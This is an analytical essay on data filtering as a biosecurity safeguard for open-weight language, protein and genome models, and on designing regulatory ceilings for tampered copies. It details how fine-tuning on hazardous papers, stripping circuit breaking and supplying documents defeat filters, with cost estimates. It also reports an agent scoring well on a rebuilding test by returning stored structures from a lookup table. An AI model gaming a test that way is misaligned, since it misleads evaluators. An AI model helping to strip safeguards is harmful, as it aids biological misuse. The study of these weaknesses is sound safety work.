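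Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning the filtered models would restore the knowledge, and they recommended that later researchers do so. Their study is evidence that a large developer can filter without obvious damage to a model, but it does not show that the effect of filtering would survive tampering.

An experiment by Roland and colleagues may help explain why OpenAI saw so little benefit from halving gpt-oss's biology text. They labelled only half the training data for models with 400 million parameters, so the filter missed half the hazardous text. The filtered model predicted text on the filtered subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The two cases differ in many ways, but in both the model could still learn a good deal from the text on the subject that remained.

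Roland and colleagues did better with their own method, which directs what a model learns about each hazardous subject into a separate part of the network that the developer can delete before publishing the weights. With the same labels missing, their method lowered the figure from 85% to 60%. With complete labels, it removed about as much knowledge of those subjects as filtering did and resisted fine-tuning about as well.

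### How far the test models are from released ones

O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model knew much less about hazardous biology than an ordinary open-weight model of similar size. It answered 43.2% of the 868 questions correctly, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had trained on far more text, answered 64.6%. The experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would keep such a model's score down to 35%. More training text gives a filter more chances to miss something, and Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples it misses. In that case, the benefits of filtering could shrink again beyond some model size.

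The measurements are also narrow. Roland and colleagues measured only how well models predict text. O'Brien and colleagues relied on multiple-choice questions that still had the flaws of WMDP-Bio after cleaning. Neither team tested whether a filtered model could guide someone through laboratory work, which OpenAI tried to measure with its troubleshooting tests.

The 6.9-billion-parameter models also had no chat training, although almost every model people download for everyday use has had it. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation they create in pretraining. Rathi and Radford did train their largest models to chat, then asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. The models trained with medical tokens filtered out were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. Filtering whole documents, as O'Brien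 and colleagues did, had a milder effect.

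## What filtering does not withstand

Someone who downloads a filtered model can fine-tune it on the kind of text the filter removed, or give it the relevant documents along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues tried both attacks on their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering slowed the fine-tuning attack considerably but gave little protection when the documents were supplied, and none of the defences they tested withstood both attacks together.

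### The cost of 305 million tokens

The main fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues interpret as the total for four runs. They estimate that one run that updates all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours, which costs about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

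The 17 hours could also be the time for each run, in which case one run would cost about $170. The lower estimate is probably right, because a model and dataset of this size should need roughly 10 hours if the chip works at a third of its top speed. At the same price per token, the original training would have cost about $90,000. Building the filter and running it over the training text took about 15 times as much computing as one run of the fine-tuning attack.

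These costs exclude the data. The attack used about 24,000 papers already selected for WMDP, and O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining such a collection may be an attacker's main obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. They suggest that a comparable collection might require tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help, and that text on real weapons could be much harder to assemble than text on WMDP's fairly harmless stand-in subjects. If so, computing would be less than 1% of the total cost.

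But the $200,000 is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay. It covers the exam questions as well as the papers, and cybersecurity as well as biology. The papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so much of the money presumably went on experts' time. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a collection affects the result of training on it. A carelessly chosen set of papers might work nearly as well as an expert's selection or barely work at all. The full cost of undoing the filter could therefore be anywhere from under a hundred dollars to tens of thousands.

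Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their $50 figure assumes a suitable dataset is already available, and that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Neither obstacle depends on what the developer did to the weights.

### How much knowledge came back

The two teams disagree about what the $50 attack achieves. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say in their own account on EleutherAI's blog that every model's score rose during the attack, but the filtered models were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one.

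The experiment ended after two passes through the papers, and the filtered models had not caught up by then. The phrase "up to 10,000 steps" refers to the length of attack the models resisted, not the time needed for a full recovery. The $50 therefore paid for a partial recovery, and the experiment did not measure the cost of a complete one.

A partial recovery could still take a model over a capability ceiling. Before the attack, the strong-filter model answered 35.4% of the 868 multiple-choice questions correctly and the unfiltered model 43.0%. If the ceiling were 40%, the filtered model would cross it after gaining about 40 correct answers, still about 25 short of the unfiltered model's original score. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant if the score stays below the unfiltered model's after tampering. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a filter has any effect,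 but a regulator with a fixed limit would need the tampered model's actual score.

Recovery also depends heavily on how it is measured. In *DETER*, the study that added suppression to filtering, a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is a three-thousandth of the text used in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues. It is roughly the length of a novel, too short to cover much of medicine. The model probably learned the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which help much more with predicting the next word than with passing a virology exam. The studies also differ in subject, filter and model size, so the measure may not explain the whole difference.

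### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Wei, Siegel and Henderson write in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers also rely on filtering to prevent misuse of open-weight models that process biological sequences instead of language. Some of these models treat a protein as a string of amino acids and learn by filling in those hidden during training. Biologists can use a trained model to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The worry is that similar predictions could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

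In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues published the most direct test of how durable filtering is in such models. They trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. At each size they trained one model on the full protein collection and others with some or all viral proteins removed. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

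Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins. On two harder tasks, it had a clear effect only on the larger models. The first task was to predict which mutations most harm a protein's function, scored by how closely the model's ranking matches laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). Averaged over 31 sets of viral measurements, filtering lowered the score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. On the second task, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other, filtering lowered accuracy on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion.

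The models' performance on other proteins hardly changed. Accuracy on the folding task rose slightly at the smallest size and at the two largest, by 0.7 points at 650 million parameters and 0.6 at 3 billion.

The effect of filtering grew with model size because the filtered models improved less on viral mutations than the unfiltered models did. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered model's score for viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. For mutations in other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23. This agrees with what Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found in language models.

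The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's decline in ability to fill in viral sequences. They were also the family on which the unfiltered models performed best. For some other families, filtering barely affected the mutation scores. A filter can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have learned, and even without filtering, these models were not very good on many viruses. ESM-2 does worse on viral proteins than other protein models do, so a filter might have more to remove from those models.

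Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. They counted an ability as recovered when the model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The largest model recovered the ability to fill in viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The table applies the same hourly price to their compute estimates for the other sizes.

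| Parameters | Cost to recover viral sequence prediction | Cost to recover viral mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | no significant loss |
| 150 million | $1.00 to $1.45 | no significant loss |
| 650 million | $13 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $24 |

The middle column probably overstates the cost for the viruses that matter most, because it covers viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, the group on which performance took longest to recover. At 650 million parameters, performance on the group that the researchers labelled pathogens of concern recovered for about $4 to $6. The altered models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but by less than a tenth of what they regained on viral ones.

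Fine-tuning recovered part of the loss without any viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, or 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed a third of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning filtered language models on encyclopaedia text taught them nothing hazardous. Encyclopaedia text contains little virology, whereas all proteins obey the same chemistry, so training on one kind of protein can help with another.

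The protein results give a rough idea of what a full recovery might have cost in the language-model experiment. Judging by the compute it used, the 3-billion-parameter protein model needed 0.8 to 1.4 billion tokens, or about 0.25% to 0.45% of its original training. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used only 0.06% of their model's. If their model needed the same share as the protein model, a full recovery would cost roughly $230 to $400 in computing. An attacker would also have to train on the same papers nine or more times, or find new ones. The two kinds of model may well behave differently, but the dispute over whether $50 was enough probably matters little to an attacker who has the data.

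The cost of recovery rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost of recovering sequence prediction rose by a factor of three to six. If cost grew only in proportion to size beyond that, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost $5,000 to $8,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but not the attacker with a seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

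Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have produced a bigger gap for tampering to close. They tried only one way of tampering and think cheaper ones may exist. Their cost figures also leave out finding the sequences, which is fair for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. Filtering is therefore harder to make work for protein models than for a subject where the key documents are rare or secret.

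They conclude that filtering is "moderately effective" but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data. They also found that when a filter removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families and seldom made up for the missing data from its knowledge of the others. A filter that removed a dangerous family might therefore last longer if that family's sequences were hard to get.

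### Genome models

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to tell which variants of the virus behind Covid-19 escape the immune system, although the fine-tuning data contained no sequences from that virus.

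That second ability was weak. The model scored 0.6, meaning it ranked an escape variant above an ordinary one about 60% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning restored. Their own experiment avoids this problem because they trained an unfiltered model at every size.

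Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, worked with Princeton University and others on a set of tests called BioRiskEval. They report that fine-tuning restored Evo 2's ability to model an excluded type of virus in less than an hour on one H100, which would cost under $4 at the price Maiwald and colleagues use. They also found that, before any retraining, the filtered model's internal activity contained signals that predicted dangerous traits of viruses about as well as those in unfiltered models.

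This complicates the usual explanation that filtering lasts because the knowledge is missing. Evo 2 was not trained on those viruses, but it had learned enough about genomes in general to make some predictions about them. The unfiltered models may also have been poor at these tasks, in which case matching them means little. Scale AI puts the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects of mutations at only about 0.2, which it considers far too low for reliable malicious use.

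This shows that leaving data out of training doesn't keep the abilities out for long when other people can get the data. It doesn't show that fine-tuning turns Evo 2 into a practical weapon. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a policy analysis, concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It adds that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, a barrier that would be lower if AI agents can now do some of the work.

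### Documents supplied with the question

Filtering keeps certain facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still read them in its context, which is the text it is given to work from. Someone who wants an answer about a pathogen can paste a paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool that finds one. Researchers call this use of documents in-context retrieval, and it requires no change to the weights.

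To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts were supposed to know the answers already, and non-experts to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers tested the models twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

The filtered models scored close to chance when answering from memory. When given the abstract, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. The small gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine the text it is given with what it learned in training.

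This test is easier than real research because the model always gets a passage that contains the answer, with nothing misleading around it. Real research requires reading many papers that disagree and noticing what they leave out, which a model with no background in virology might do badly. The test shows that a filtered model can read a hazardous abstract, but carrying out a project takes much more than that.

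Circuit breaking helped when O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models. The models failed to answer biology questions even with the answer in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. It also made the models harder to manipulate with example questions and answers in the prompt.

But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed. An attacker who faces both safeguards can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and supply the filtered knowledge in documents. Because the attacker doesn't have to put that knowledge back into the weights, filtering's resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning gives no protection on questions that a document can answer.

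Supplied documents also complicate a capability ceiling. A test like WMDP-Bio measures the knowledge stored in a model, so a filtered model may legitimately score below the ceiling. If the regulator allowed documents during the test, nearly any model with good reading comprehension would score above it, even without special knowledge of biology. An open-book ceiling would have to use tasks that a person with the same documents could not easily do alone. OpenAI took a small step in this direction with gpt-oss by giving the altered model a web browser and comparing its scores with those of human experts.

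O'Brien and colleagues think in-context retrieval could be useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A company could train a single filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts. This requires controlling access to the database, which nobody can do for a downloaded model whose users supply their own documents.

### O'Brien's change of mind

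In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues addressed the problem of search tools, arguing that a model with a search tool was likely to add little because a person could use the same tool directly. On this view, filtering covered the important case, because the model wouldn't know hard-to-find information and people didn't need a model to find the rest.

Some public statements at the time claimed more than the study's results supported. The University of Oxford (2025), one of the institutions behind the study, quoted Stephen Casper, who led it with O'Brien, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the study, however, the filtered models' scores rose during the attack.

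In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on relevant data or supply it in the prompt. He worried that his paper had been too optimistic and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He said the paper discussed limitations but mostly demonstrated what filtering could do, and he now thought it should have put more weight on how filtering fails.

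He also withdrew the argument about search tools. He had based it too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, which added little for someone who already had the information. By the following autumn he was using AI agents around the clock to run his experiments, and they helped him enormously even though he knows how to program.

The old argument treated a model as a source of information, like a library. In 2025, the user had to look up any fact the model lacked, and the model could do no more with that fact than the user could. Now an agent can look it up, read the papers, work out what to do next and carry out part of the work. O'Brien's experience was in programming, so it doesn't show how much an agent would help someone make a pathogen, but it does remove the main reason for thinking that in-context retrieval was harmless.

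He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the hazardous subject and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the documents, and that building one needs new science more than larger versions of known methods. He says aggressive filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable. One reason to agree is that a stronger model can work out more from the general biology and chemistry that any useful filter leaves in.

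Several people who replied to O'Brien were less worried. One had been pessimistic about filtering but had become more hopeful, without giving a reason. Another had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as robust. A third argued that companies that advertise filtering mostly release weak models anyway. O'Brien answered by citing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The headlines were about Moonshot curbing the model's hacking ability, but the benchmark results behind them looked weak to him. He also did not think anyone could call the model inconsequential.

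The best evidence for optimism comes from *DETER*. In its method, the developer trains the model on filtered data and, once every 50 steps, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At 113 million parameters, the resulting model needed three times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model, and at about a billion parameters it needed 20 times as much. The method did somewhat more damage than filtering alone to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, but little to its general ability.

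A trend like that would be valuable if it continued in models hundreds of times larger. But twenty times as much text was still only 2.1 million tokens, which a single H100 can process in under a minute for a model of that size. When the researchers kept fine-tuning well past that point, the model had lost its advantage on medical questions over one trained with individual medical words removed by the end. The method also addresses only half of what O'Brien asks for, since it makes a subject harder to learn through fine-tuning but does not address a model's use of a paper that someone gives it.

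## Whether the ceiling should apply to the altered model

Filtering slows an attacker more than other tested safeguards do, but enough of the right text, or a few pasted documents, will still get around it. Several groups that have studied the problem think a regulator can fairly hold a developer to more than what the released model does, though a regulator might see these weaknesses as a reason not to. The groups include OpenAI, Z.ai (the developer of GLM-5.2), and a team of researchers from universities and the UK government.

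### The case for testing altered copies

In November 2026, Z.ai set out its position with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). Under the framework, developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could extract from it through fine-tuning. They may release weights without restriction only if the risk is broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies too. The framework is voluntary and contains no test scores, but it is a considerable change for Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

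Casper and colleagues also call tests under tampering necessary for assessing the real-world risks of open models. One reason is that a person who downloads a model can also make any other model that a short training run could produce from it, and only one person has to do the work. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools
- skilled developers with one machine and public fine-tuning software
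- professional teams that can retrain a whole model
- well-resourced actors with money, computing power and private data comparable to a developer's

A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, and ordinary users can then run the altered model. People already share models this way. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, notes that anyone can download such copies from Hugging Face.

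Restored knowledge can spread in the same way. Maiwald and colleagues took their largest filtered protein model and a copy that had relearned the missing viral proteins, then trained both further on laboratory measurements. On viral mutations, the filtered model was 0.063 behind an unfiltered model given the same training, a gap that could be due to chance. The restored copy was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model. Anyone who downloads a restored copy gets roughly what an unfiltered model would have given them, without having to restore the knowledge themselves.

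Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot withdraw and people download more than 3 million times a month. If a test finds a problem after the weights are released, the developer can use the result when building its next model but cannot stop people from using the released one.

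The remaining argument for applying the ceiling to the altered model is that a test of the unaltered model mostly measures how often it refuses. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a pilot test in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorism. The article adds that people can probably remove the guardrails of any open-weight model, so the same test could give a very different figure after a little fine-tuning.

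This argument applies less to proxy benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, because models seldom refuse their fairly harmless questions. But unlearning can mislead testers on these benchmarks, just as refusals do on others. The Llama model would have passed a 40% ceiling applied to the released model, because circuit breaking had lowered its score to 26%, but tampering then raised the score back to 66%. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

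### Enough data can teach a model anything

One objection is that no capable model could pass. Casper and colleagues concede that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can only hope to make this onerous. A ceiling that literally covered every possible altered copy would forbid the release of any model able to learn, even one whose training data never mentioned viruses.

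The reply is to limit the attack, and the four groups of misusers are a rough guide to where the limit might go. The main fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used two chips, so a skilled developer could run it if somebody supplied the papers. A well-resourced actor could train a model from scratch and would hardly need the released weights, so a test with that actor's budget would reveal little about the release.

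That suggests an upper limit on the attacker's budget that a test should assume. Once altering a model costs as much as getting the same ability some other way, the model's release has made no difference. Training one of O'Brien's models from scratch would cost about $90,000 in computing, so there would be little point in testing it against an attacker who spends that much. The limit is far higher for a leading model, which is why OpenAI could assume an attacker who had a seven-figure budget but still couldn't build an equivalent of gpt-oss.

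Any limit below that leaves out some attackers who have more resources, and the regulator has to decide which ones it is willing to leave out. Tse and colleagues do not settle this, because they describe the four groups in words and give no amount of money or computing for any of them.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

Another objection is that a ceiling could ban a model without protecting anyone, because people can already download one that is at least as capable. For example, Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores more than 20 points higher on the cleaned-up WMDP-Bio questions than the unfiltered model that O'Brien's team built.

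*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed this objection into a method for assessing marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists its six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, then estimates the risk that would exist without open models and the defences that would exist against it. The assessor then gathers evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, analyses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

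When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly judged studies of AI and biological risk to be early-stage and often speculative. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be evaluated in marginal terms.

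Supporters of testing altered models largely accept this. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI weighed added harm more heavily for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little after publication. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when a model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible.

But the objection doesn't justify testing only the unaltered model. To find out what a release adds, testers have to compare what people could do with an altered version of the new model to what they could already do with altered versions of existing ones. They can't learn this by comparing which requests the unaltered models refuse.

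The evidence has also changed since 2024. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus from scratch, compared with using only the internet. That result concerns AI models in general. A new model might add a lot of risk compared with the internet alone but none compared with models already in circulation, so its marginal risk depends on which comparison the regulator chooses.

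### Responsibility for an altered copy

A developer could object that whoever trains a model on hazardous papers has made the dangerous version and should be responsible for it. The objection has some merit, since a university that releases a model should not be liable for whatever a government laboratory manages to do with it.

In practice it may be hard to find the responsible person. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several jurisdictions, which makes it difficult to determine who is accountable. One person might remove the refusals, another add specialist training and a third upload the result, without any of them knowing the eventual user. Hosting sites struggle to identify the models that break their rules. Existing laws also mostly place no duties on someone who makes a small modification. The EU, for example, sets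 its threshold at a third of the original compute.

Punishment also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. Only the original developer is certain to be able to act before anyone else has the weights.

A tampering budget could be used to divide responsibility. The developer would be responsible for what others can do to the model within the budget, and anyone who spends more would be responsible for the result. METR's hypothetical biology start-up, which retrains gpt-oss at great expense and publishes the new weights, would then have to test its own version. The university would not have to anticipate what the government laboratory could do to its model by spending more than the budget.

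### Small and academic developers

Tampering tests could be a heavy burden for a small group. They require people who can fine-tune models well, a collection of hazardous text and enough knowledge of biology to interpret the results. TamperBench tried 360 combinations of attack and settings on every model. A company like OpenAI can run that many tests, but a university department with a modest model may decide not to publish it.

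Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to the model's ability. Releases that outperform the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. Those well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation, with the industry and wider community largely governing themselves.

This would spare most academic developers, but a model's general ability is a poor guide to the risk from specialised tools. A protein model with 3 billion parameters is far behind the frontier at conversation and programming, but it may be among the best at predicting viral mutations. The framework covers only general-purpose models, so a regulator would need a separate rule for biological ones.

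A basic test doesn't have to use much computing power. The hazardous papers and the expertise are harder to obtain, but a government institute could keep one vetted collection of papers and run a standard test for developers who can't run their own. That would also keep small groups from assembling dangerous datasets.

Researchers sometimes need to publish a model because it has hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI released its unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that others could study the difference. A strict absolute ceiling might forbid such a release, but a ceiling set relative to existing models would allow it, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already scores higher than the unfiltered model.

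### A threshold, a budget and a baseline

A workable ceiling on altered models therefore has to specify how capable a model may be, how much effort the test assumes and what the result is compared with. One way to write it is:

S(M, B) − S₀ ≤ T

M is the model the developer wants to release. B is the tampering budget, including the number of attempts and any documents supplied with the questions. S(M, B) is the highest score that any altered copy of M can reach within that budget while still working normally. S₀ is the baseline score, which represents what people can do without the release. T is the threshold, here the number of points by which the altered model may exceed the baseline.

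S(M, B) is a maximum because an attacker keeps the best copy. O'Brien and colleagues plot the average of their four fine-tuning runs, which is sensible for comparing safeguards, but a regulator would want the highest result.

The formula sets an absolute ceiling if the baseline, S₀, is 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test. It limits marginal risk if S₀ is the best score from existing open-weight models after the same amount of tampering. A regulator could apply both versions, much as OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both a fixed danger level and rival models.

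The rule needs a budget, a baseline and a threshold. Without a budget, S(M, B) has no limit and every capable model fails. Without a baseline, the rule can't distinguish a new danger from one that people could already download. And if the regulator names no threshold, developers can argue over whether a difference of two questions matters.

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a formula like this. This judgement would also consider how well a society can withstand misuse, for instance whether companies that make DNA check their orders. On their view, a model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a badly prepared one. A test score can't measure that preparedness directly, but a regulator could raise T as defences improve.

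### One filtered model under four budgets

The strong-filter model from O'Brien and colleagues shows how much the budget matters. If a regulator used the 868 cleaned-up questions and set the ceiling 18 points above the score expected from guessing, the ceiling would be 43%, about what the unfiltered model scores before tampering. No regulator has proposed this illustrative threshold.

| Tampering budget | Published result for the filtered model | Under a 43% ceiling |
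|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | Passes |
| A few hundred steps of fine-tuning | Recovers slowly | Probably passes |
| 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Score rises but stays noticeably below the unfiltered model's | Probably passes |
| The same fine-tuning, with documents supplied | No tested defence holds | Fails, unless the baseline is a person with the same documents |

Filtering makes the most practical difference in the second row. Three hundred steps is 3% of the full attack, or about 9 million tokens. A model that relied on a safeguard added after pretraining would probably fail here.

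The verdict at 10,000 steps is less certain. If the filtered model was compared with an unfiltered model that had gone through the same fine-tuning, the unfiltered model's score had presumably risen above 43%, and the filtered model could have exceeded 43% while still scoring lower. The highest of the four runs could also exceed the ceiling even if the average does not.

The scores in the last row come from a separate test in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied abstracts with the questions, so those scores are not directly comparable with a 43% ceiling. In that test, the filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered one, so they fail if the ceiling is meant to keep a model less capable than an ordinary one.

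But a non-expert with the abstract should also find those questions trivial. If the baseline is a person reading the same abstract, the model adds almost nothing, so it passes.

Small changes to the other two quantities also reverse the result. With 10 points allowed above guessing, the ceiling is 35% and the model fails even before it is altered. With 15 points, the ceiling is 40%, and whether the model passes after fine-tuning depends on the exact scores. An inspector could get those scores by reproducing the attack, since EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page explains how to load the whole family of models for further training.

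If the baseline is instead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scores 64.6%, the filtered model starts 29 points below it and would need about 250 more correct answers to match it. The unfiltered model also passes, by more than 21 points, so the developer could have passed without filtering.

### Cheaper computing and skill for hire

A regulator has to choose a unit for the budget as well as an amount. Training steps are easy to reproduce but are a poor measure of cost. A fixed share of the model's original training compute would test large models more severely than small ones, since Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need a smaller share to recover a missing subject.

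Money is probably the most natural measure of an attacker's resources, but a fixed sum buys more computing each year. Because released weights stay public, the test has to allow for people who will alter the model years later. If the price of computing halves every two years, an attacker with $10,000 could buy five years from now what costs about $57,000 today. A regulator that wanted the ceiling to hold against that attacker for five years would have to test with about $57,000 now.

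The cost of skilled work may be falling faster. In October 2026 AISI and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves, could rebuild specialised biological software. Each agent received a scientific paper or only its abstract, the training data, one graphics chip and 12 hours, but no internet access. It had to design and train a working tool, which the researchers compared with the original on one measure of performance.

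The easiest task was to generate valid drug-like molecules, as a closed-source design tool does, and all four agents matched or nearly matched that tool. The second task was to rebuild ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a protein of a given shape. With the full paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 112.5% of the original's score on its best attempt. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, reached 97.7%. The original developers' training code reached only 89% in the same 12 hours.

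No agent clearly rebuilt even the selected function of RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates new protein structures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored well only by returning known structures from a lookup table. Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. The official training code also scored zero within the time limit, so the task may have been impossible on one chip in 12 hours.

Each attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, including the chip and the agent's fees. Muthupandiyan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier effort by dozens of academics to retrain the protein-folding system AlphaFold2 from scratch. That was a much larger job, so the comparison exaggerates the saving, but the agents clearly did work that used to require a specialist.

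Some of the success may come from memory, because another AI model examined the records and found clear or suggestive signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts. The scores also cover only selected functions, and an agent that concentrates on one measure can beat the original on that measure without building a better tool.

*ReproBAIT* tests whether agents can build new tools, not whether they can tamper with released ones, but GovAI warns that agents could help people do both. Adapting a finished model is presumably easier than designing and training one from an abstract, so a budget that assumes an amateur can't manage fine-tuning is probably already out of date. Testers could assume the amateur has an agent and include its fees in the budget. Claude Fable 5 refused the *ReproBAIT* tasks, but an attacker could use an open-weight agent such as Kimi K3 instead.

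The researchers supplied the training data, so the study doesn't show that agents can find or assemble a hazardous collection. If agents can't, getting the data will account for a growing share of the difficulty of an attack. A regulator would then have to specify carefully which documents the tester may use, because ample computing power is of little use without them.

The budget should also cover how long the altered model may work on each task. AISI found that raising the usual compute limits in a test changes an agent's measured ability. A model that stays under the ceiling with an hour per task could exceed it with a day, without further changes to its weights.

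### A baseline that rises with each release

Suppose the best available open-weight model scores 40% after tampering, and a regulator allows each new release to exceed the existing best by up to five points. The next model may score 45%, and the one after that 50%. After six releases, the best model could score 70% even though every release complied with the rule.

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into large ones even when every release looks acceptable by itself. They advise developers to review periodically whether the trend should change the threshold.

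A relative rule also depends on the least careful developer. Once one company has published a capable model without filtering its data, competitors can stop filtering and still pass. Nobody can recall that model, so the baseline stays raised even if the company later changes its policy.

Regulators must also decide whether closed models count toward the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* includes them among the alternatives for judging marginal risk. But closed models come with refusals and monitoring, so their full ability isn't available to everyone. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months at hacking, so if closed models counted at full strength, the baseline would nearly always exceed a new open-weight model's hacking ability, and the rule would rarely stop a release. It would be more consistent to measure closed models as the public can use them and open-weight models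 as people can alter them.

Freezing the baseline would stop the drift, but the original objection would gradually apply again. A regulator still using the models of January 2027 as the baseline in 2030 could ban releases weaker than models people had already downloaded.

A regulator could compromise by setting both a limit on each increase and an absolute cap. With a cap of 60% in the example above, the fourth new model would just pass and the fifth would fail. This works only if the rules cover the developers capable of exceeding the cap. If a company outside the regulator's jurisdiction publishes a model that scores 65%, blocking a similar one within it gives little protection and denies people the model's benefits.

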